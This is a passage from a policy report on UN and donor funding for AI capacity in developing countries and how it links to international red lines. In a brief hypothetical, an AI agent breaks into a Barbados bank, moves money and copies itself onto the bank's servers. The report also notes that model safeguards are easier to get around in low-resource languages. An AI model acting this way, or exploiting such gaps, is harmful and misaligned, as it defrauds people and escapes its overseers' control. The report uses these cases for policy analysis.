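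The UN has a small fund for digital work in general, the Digital Cooperation Fund. According to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026, more than two years after the fund's launch. The proposed AI fund would be about 350 times as large. The existing fund has helped set up the Panel and the Dialogue, and is raising money so that people from developing countries can attend. It also supports safeguards for digital identity and payment systems. Nine countries are applying these safeguards, and 16 more have asked for help doing so.

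Officials launched a UN AI Resource Hub at the Geneva Dialogue in July. An attendee's account in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports 508 AI tools in use across the UN and describes the work as still spread across many bodies. More money alone would not fix that fragmentation, and a fund that added another office could make it worse.

### The main providers

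The sums below are announcements or pledges, not records of spending. An announcement is a donor's statement of intent, a commitment is a signed agreement to pay, and a disbursement is money that has left the donor's account.

| Provider | Programme | Sum | Recipients | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Training seminars; World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | None stated | Developing countries; 29 founding members | Members sign a founding agreement |
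| United States | American AI Exports Program (2025) | No fixed total | Foreign buyers | The technology must be American, and export controls apply |
| EU | Global Gateway (2021) | €300 billion by 2027, mostly not for AI | Developing countries | Loans, guarantees and grants |
| Britain | AI for Development (2023) | £80 million with partners, including £38 million from Britain | Mainly African countries | Grants for research and skills |
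| United Arab Emirates | AI for Development Initiative (2025) | $1 billion | African countries | Runs partly through Abu Dhabi's export finance office |
| African Development Bank and UN Development Programme | AI 10 Billion Initiative (2026) | At least $1 billion | African countries, starting with five | Money to be raised from others |
| Current AI | Public-interest AI projects (2025) | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | Projects worldwide | Grants and partnerships |
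| Microsoft | Investment in the Global South (2026) | $50 billion by 2030 | Countries where it expands | Mostly commercial |

China has created the most ambitious new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Stan (2026) describes the agreement as a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

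Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. But Xinhua's reports mention no budget, computing centre or training target, so for now WAICO gives its members a forum and perhaps some influence over later programmes.

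**The United States** has moved from aid towards exports. In September 2024, the Biden administration and eight companies announced more than $100 million for AI access, skills and data in developing countries. The Trump administration then closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for much of America's digital aid, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department in July 2025.

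That same month, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of processors, data systems, models, security and applications, which the US government can then support with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A country with money could find this quicker than buying each part separately. The program is a poor substitute for a grant to a tier 0 country, because someone still has to pay for the package.

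The **EU** launched €200 billion of investment in AI in 2025, which Guterres counted among the large new announcements, but the money is mainly for Europe's own industry. **Britain** supports African researchers through its programme with Canada, but is cutting its total aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, which leaves less money for anything new.

**India** has concentrated on its own researchers and companies, offering them more than 38,000 AI processors at about 65 rupees an hour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggested that India use its public supercomputers to give partner countries computing credits, host models in many languages and train their officials. This was sensible, since India already has the machines and the staff. The declaration that governments endorsed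 in New Delhi two months later set aside no computing time for other countries.

The United Arab Emirates made the Gulf's largest pledge at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Its charities are also active. *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI* (Al Mahmoud, 2026) describes an agreement signed in New York in September as part of a UAE-led push for philanthropic AI.

**Development banks** usually lend money, and they also try to attract it from others. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their joint AI 10 Billion initiative in October, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The initiative is named for the amount they hope to attract, not for money the bank has set aside.

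**Companies** announce the largest sums, but much of their money pays for data centres they will own and charge people to use. These can still help a country, as a privately owned mobile network does. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says that companies are already investing to expand access, and that governments must provide supportive policies for the benefits to spread. Philanthropic projects are much smaller. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their communities by 2028, or $50,000 a clinic.

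### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres's report counts 92 UN members as vulnerable: the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. If $3 billion were divided equally among them, each would get $32.6 million.

To see how much computing that buys, take one of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The company's chief executive put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, and prices vary with the size of the order. The other costs here are rough assumptions for four years of use:

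- processor: $40,000
- its share of the server, network, storage and cooling: $30,000
- electricity: 2 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.15 × 4 years, or about $10,500
- staff and repairs: $10,000

The total is about $90,000. The fund would also have to pay for skills, data and national strategies, so suppose a third of it went to compute.

| Size of fund | Share per country | Processors if all of it buys compute | Processors if a third does |
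|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10.9 million | 120 | 40 |
| $3 billion | $32.6 million | 360 | 120 |

A country could not build a frontier model with 120 processors. If each performed 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would have to run continuously for almost three years to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By then the model would be far out of date.

Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it would take about 11 hours to further train an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of local text. For many languages, finding that much text would be harder than finding the computing time. A fund of this size could therefore let a university adapt and run useful models, which is roughly what Guterres meant by a minimum capacity.

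The processors would be good value only if people used them. Spread over every hour of four years, $90,000 comes to $2.57 an hour, less than the several dollars cloud companies often charge for similar machines. If the processors sat idle half the time, because of power cuts or a lack of trained users, the cost per hour of use would double to more than $5. This is a good argument for the regional pools proposed in Barbados, in which several countries could keep one set of machines busy.

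The equal division is also artificial, because the 92 countries include Singapore, which counts as a small island developing state, and landlocked Kazakhstan, which opened a national supercomputer in 2025. Guterres wanted the fund to begin with the countries that have least. If only half of the 92 received money, each of those would get twice as much.

Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investment that year. That is $3 billion every five and a half days. If each of the 92 countries bought 120 processors, they would have about 11,000 between them, while xAI had some 200,000 at one site in Memphis in 2025. The fund would not close the gap in computing power, and judging it by that standard would be unfair.

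### Evidence on results

The distribution of computing power has changed little for the poorest countries. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated the same year that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15 per cent. Epoch's data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but computing power is so concentrated that this uncertainty matters little.

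These figures show where computers are located. Ownership is even more concentrated, because American and Chinese companies also run many of the data centres in other countries. A new data centre in Nairobi could therefore raise Kenya's figure without giving Kenyans any more control over computing power.

Training figures that cover more than attendance need careful reading. Guterres's report says that over 87 per cent of graduates from a German programme for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official does not implement a national strategy alone, and several graduates from the same ministry could all claim the same one. The report also does not compare the graduates' countries with similar countries that sent nobody, some of which would have written strategies anyway.

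Fourteen countries had nominated institutions to the UN-supported network of AI centres by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, and more have done so since. The nominations show that governments are interested, but not whether a centre in Guinea, for example, has since received any help from one in Brazil.

The evidence on earlier digital aid is better because researchers ran experiments. In Peru, the government gave laptops to children in rural primary schools under the One Laptop per Child programme. Julian Cristia and colleagues compared randomly chosen schools that received laptops with others that had to wait, and found no improvement in mathematics or language after 15 months. A follow-up about ten years later found no significant academic benefit either. The children used the laptops, but teachers received little help in building lessons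 around them.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better result. Secondary school pupils in Edo State spent six weeks in after-school English sessions with an AI chatbot, guided by teachers. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils who did not take part, a large gain for a short programme. The researchers tested the pupils soon afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the gain lasted.

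Access to AI can even do harm. In an experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference. Businesses that were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while struggling ones did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because their owners asked about harder problems that generic advice did little to solve.

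The UN's scientific Panel reached a compatible conclusion in November 2026, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The Panel found that expertise, relevant data and effective institutions matter as well as compute, models and training numbers. It also found documented benefits from AI applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. Donors should probably fund more of these applications, and test them as the World Bank did, before paying for large general-purpose computing centres.

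Critics also reasonably object to training without equipment. An engineer who returns from a course in Shanghai or London to a university with no processors will find it hard to use what the course taught, and may emigrate. Peru's experience suggests that sending equipment alone is no better. Training providers can fairly reply that cloud computing is now cheap enough to rent for practice, at least where the internet connection is good. Including a year of computing credits would add little to the cost of a course and would meet most of the objection.

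### Dependence on suppliers

The broadest criticism is that capacity-building can leave countries more dependent on foreign companies. Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made this case in a July 2026 statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation. They argued that a few American and Chinese companies dominate AI, while communities in the Global South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a say in the result. They also argued that even open models do not solve the problem, because people often have to run them on a private company's infrastructure.

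The coalitions give no source for their claim that these companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, but their general point does not depend on the exact number.

A supplier can also withdraw its services suddenly. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not India, imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A health ministry that ran its hospitals on one company's AI would be in a much weaker position than Nayara if it were cut off during an epidemic.

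Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. China's leaders describe AI as an international public good and point to the open models that Chinese companies release. Both arguments have some merit. A ministry with no AI gains little from its independence, and a downloaded model keeps working if relations with its developer's country worsen. But a buyer of an American package may own the processors and still need American permission to buy the next generation, and a Chinese developer can stop publishing its newest models.

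The coalitions want a global public computing facility modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. A central hub would coordinate research centres in many countries. The facility would address the dependence directly, but CERN's members pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and governments have not yet found money for a much smaller fund. Buyers can protect themselves more cheaply through contracts that guarantee them their data in a standard format, the right to run other companies' models on the same machines, and long notice before any service ends.

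### Aid tied to exports

Donors "tie" aid when they require recipients to spend it on goods from the donor's country. The OECD estimates that this raises costs by 15 to 30 per cent. If a tied programme raised the price of computing by 20 per cent, the money in the earlier example would buy 100 processors instead of 120.

In his order on the American AI Exports Program, Trump openly gives reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries as one aim. It is fairer to criticise the programme for replacing grants, at least in the administration's priorities, than for promoting exports, which is its purpose. The Emirati initiative's purpose is less clear, because the government presents it as help for African development while an export finance office helps to run it.

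Providers reply that a complete package from one country is more likely to work than parts from six suppliers, and that taxpayers are more willing to support programmes that also create jobs at home. The second argument is realistic, but it does not help the recipient compare prices. Publishing each contract's cost per processor-hour would let a finance minister see how much more the country was paying because the aid was tied.

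### Surveillance technology supplied as aid

Some earlier digital assistance strengthened police and intelligence services. Chinese companies built Ecuador's emergency response system, ECU-911, with Chinese loans. It let police watch thousands of street cameras, and the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the country's domestic intelligence agency also received the footage. In Uganda, the police bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which Huawei denied.

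As defenders of these projects point out, cities everywhere use cameras against crime, and the host government decides how to use them. But a supplier that knows how a government treats its opponents can foresee some of the uses.

Privacy International and other groups similarly objected that the EU had used development money to give African governments surveillance equipment and training, partly to control migration. In 2022 the European Ombudsman found that the European Commission could not show that it had consistently assessed the human rights risks, and asked it to do so before future projects. The same assessment would suit AI programmes, because a computing centre built for weather forecasts and crop research can also be used to search a city's camera footage for faces.

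## How do capacity-building and red lines depend on each other?

A government cannot enforce a red line unless someone in the country can detect a breach. Suppose a foreign company's AI agent gets into a bank in Barbados, moves money and leaves a copy of itself on the bank's servers. Someone has to read the server logs to discover that the intruder was an AI agent. A regulator then needs the legal power to demand the developer's records. A country without these people and powers might treat the incident as ordinary fraud, even if it had signed a treaty against AI systems that copy themselves.

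Many countries are in that position. Global Issues reported that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. About 25 countries count as low-income, so most have no team. Such incidents can be costly. A 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025).

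Tests done abroad do not fill the gap. According to UNIN, the UN's scientific Panel found that a model's safety protections are easier to get around in some languages with little training data. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English might therefore help in another language, and a tester in London might not notice.

Red lines also depend on capacity-building politically, because a country that agrees to limits may want help in return. Most developing countries would give up little today by promising not to build dangerous frontier models, since they cannot build them. But they would have to pay for a regulator, report incidents and perhaps admit inspectors, and they would lose an option they might want later. They also have some bargaining power, including votes at the UN, customers, and land and electricity for data centres. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations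 before the Geneva Dialogue, so few would probably support a proposal for limits that came with no help.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 members. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and may keep them. The others promise never to make or acquire any. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that have the technology must help spread its peaceful uses. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

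Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A member that exports nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons must make sure IAEA checks apply there too. The treaty does not set an amount of aid. The IAEA supports projects such as cancer treatment and crop breeding from a voluntary fund of roughly €100 million a year.

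In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since many that could have built one relied on American protection instead. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq was a member but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1991, partly at sites that inspectors did not visit.

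The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons, but this exchange has been less strict in practice than in the text. The IAEA also gives technical help to India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, so a country can get some of the benefits without giving up nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers still have thousands of weapons, which many other members regard as a broken promise to pursue disarmament.

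### The Montreal Protocol

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, because they expected their refrigerators to need the chemicals it limits and did not want to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund that only richer countries pay into. China joined the treaty the following year and India in 1992, and every UN member has now joined.

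The fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning only the extra cost of complying. Suppose a factory planned to spend $2 million on a new refrigerator line, and a line that uses a safer coolant would cost $2.6 million but save $100,000 in running costs. The fund would pay the net extra cost of $500,000.

Donors have contributed roughly $5 billion since 1991, and members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's committee, and any vote needs a majority of both donors and recipients. The fund usually pays in instalments and can reduce them if a country misses its targets. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million over about ten years to shut down its production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals.

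The treaty also gave developing countries ten more years to meet the original limits, and barred members from trading the chemicals with countries that had not joined. If a developing country does not receive the promised money or technology, it can notify the other members, who must then meet to consider the problem before they can start a non-compliance case against it.

Members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty originally targeted, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Some producers cheated, and in 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect a forbidden AI model from a distance.

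### What could carry over to AI

| Feature | Treaty | Possible form for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that come with the technology | Non-Proliferation Treaty | A country that imports thousands of advanced processors reports large training runs and admits inspectors | Smaller sites can still run copied models |
| Payment of extra costs only | Montreal Protocol | A fund pays for testers, regulators and incident teams | Members must agree which costs count |
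| Instalments tied to progress | Montreal Protocol | A testing unit gets its next payment after publishing results | A poor test can still produce a report |
| Equal votes for recipients | Montreal Protocol | Spending needs a majority of donors and of recipients | Donors may prefer their own programmes |
| Trade limits on non-members | Montreal Protocol | Members buy only from developers that accept the limits | Few countries could do without American and Chinese models |

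Paying only the extra costs of compliance looks the most useful, because the bill would be fairly small. Suppose a country employed 15 testers and regulators at $60,000 each and a ten-person incident team at $50,000 each, and spent $600,000 a year on rented computing, training and tests in local languages. That would total $2 million a year, or $184 million for the 92 vulnerable countries in the UN's financing report. These costs are guesses, but over three years they add up to $552 million, a little over half of the ozone fund's current three-year budget.

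Neither treaty is a good model for getting the leading AI countries to accept limits. Both treaties gave help to the countries whose restraint mattered, because those countries might otherwise have built bombs or produced CFCs. The strictest limits on frontier AI would fall on the United States and China, which do not need aid, so offering it could not secure their restraint. Help for poorer countries could still bring more members into an agreement, make it possible to detect breaches in more places and leave developers with fewer countries to move to.

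### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, led by Prime Minister Mia Mottley and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to the Xinhua report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The UN had expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. The organisers left out military AI and did not plan to negotiate a text.

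Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. A questioner described a case much like that of the Barbados bank and asked her whether the developer should have to pay. She said it should, allAfrica reported. But to win such a claim, Barbados would first have to prove whose agent was involved.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, the document mainly called for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity.

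Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The pools would mainly serve researchers and companies, but they could support red lines too. A pool could reserve some processors for testers, who need them to examine open-weight models. Its operators could also refuse access for banned purposes and keep logs for inspectors.

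According to Xinhua, Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reported that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The European Commission and 32 states had signed the call by 20 November, up from the Commission and 20 states two months earlier. The summit added political support, but no country took on a new obligation there.

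At the meeting, Guterres asked for a risk management framework within a year. Gill had said beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. By that description, the framework is largely capacity-building. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", yet he wanted it to spread faster in the Global South. Guterres said AI models must not evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Governments could spread AI faster and still control its safety only if testers reached new markets at about the same time as the products.

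### Safety testing as a form of aid

Guterres had made a similar point in Geneva in July. When countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, he said, "safety travels with the technology", according to a United Nations press release. Wiaterek and colleagues compare this to how the IAEA builds safety standards into its help with nuclear technology. They also argue that safety makes people more willing to adopt a technology, citing Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA. That example is weaker because M-PESA was also cheap and convenient.

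The main group of official testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Britain chairs it, and its members include the United States, the EU and France, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2025 members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that the strength of the safeguards varied by language. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has said that his country is the only member from the Global South. (Singapore also belongs, but it is one of the world's richest countries.)

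Britain has offered to share the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, said the institute was working with allies to "build capability and strengthen our resilience together", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The details so far mostly concern countries that already have testers. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes an October 2026 agreement to share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Malawi could not easily join a similar arrangement because it has no institute to exchange staff with.

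The institute's most widely available help is probably Inspect, its free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use it, and that ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. A university in Malawi could use Inspect to test an open-weight model, but would need questions written in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language.

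Researchers in developing countries have started to write such tests themselves. Five organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes the network's first five projects: tests in many languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government buyers, better evaluation methods, and studies of AI in health information systems.

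At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what English tests miss. When a pregnant woman's waters break, speakers of some local languages use a phrase that translates as "thrown away water". An AI health adviser that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Only people who know the language would think to test for this. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, but her organisation works on 50.

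The network's founder, Urvashi Aneja, sees government purchasing as a way to turn test results into policy. This seems right, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails its tests, even if the country has no AI law. The network has no enforcement power itself, and its projects concern everyday harms more than self-replication or biological weapons. It could help governments enforce red lines on how AI is used, while the official institutes are better placed to check for dangerous capabilities. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete.

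### Could limits protect the leaders?

The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called his 1998 essay on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "Against Nuclear Apartheid" because the treaty let five countries keep weapons that the rest had to renounce. Developing countries could object to AI limits on the same grounds. American and Chinese companies built their lead without a cap on training, and a cap introduced now might stop anyone else from catching up.

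A limit on dangerous capabilities would restrain the leading countries first, because their models would reach it first. Other countries could still build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific Panel concluded that frontier models are not the only route, and that countries can adapt open models or build systems for specific tasks. For example, a cap on frontier training would not stop a ministry from building a system to identify crop diseases from photographs.

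The reply is less convincing if the limits also stop developers from publishing capable open models, which poorer countries rely on. Governments could at least apply any limit to existing models as well as new ones, which would avoid a permanent exemption like the one the nuclear treaty gives countries that already had nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay would suit duties such as setting up a regulator but would make no sense for a ban on helping people build biological weapons.

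### Could donors use help as leverage?

They already use access to technology in this way. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Close allies can lose access too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a September 2026 report that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute, which relies on the companies' goodwill and had no legal power to insist on access, got it back after 17 days.

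A shared fund with published criteria and equal votes would make such pressure harder to apply, because a donor that wanted a recipient to drop a Chinese supplier would have to persuade a majority of the recipients. Donors could still stop paying, as they can with any fund. Software that a government has already downloaded and skills that its staff have learned are safer forms of help, because donors can't take them back.

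### Could help spread misuse?

A government or criminal group might misuse AI skills and processors that donors had paid for, as has happened with nuclear aid. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

But these abilities are spreading even without aid. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Criminals can download these models whether or not donors help a university in Malawi, so withholding that help would mostly hurt the people who defend Malawi's banks and hospitals.

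Some kinds of capacity-building are too risky to offer without limits. People who learn to test safeguards also learn how to defeat them, and a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons could itself contain dangerous information. Donors could share general tools and results widely but give the most sensitive tests only to vetted staff. Large computing centres call for more caution than training people does, because they could be used for surveillance.

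### Is any help conditional on accepting a limit?

None of the main UN texts, summit declarations or leaders' appeals on AI from 2024 to early December 2026 makes help with building AI capacity conditional on accepting a red line. The American-led UN resolution 78/265 comes closest because it calls for both restraint and assistance, but a country that ignored the call for restraint could still receive the assistance.

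Conditions are more common in trade. American export controls restrict who may buy advanced processors, and the EU can withdraw a model that breaks its rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let some data centre operators import more processors if they met American security requirements. The Trump administration cancelled it four months later. These conditions mainly protect the seller's security or the buyer's market. They do not offer aid in exchange for accepting a shared limit.

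Guterres's proposed framework would be a good place to try such an exchange, since it includes support for countries that could not otherwise apply it. A government might ban unauthorised copying by AI systems, report incidents and admit inspectors to its largest data centres. In return, the other members would pay for its testers and give it a share of a regional computing pool. Electricity, schooling and basic internet access should stay outside the deal, because people need them whatever their government signs. If the money did not arrive, the government could suspend its reports and inspections, much as the Montreal Protocol makes allowances for countries that do not receive the promised support. The ban would have to stay in force, because a red line should not depend on whether a payment arrives on time.
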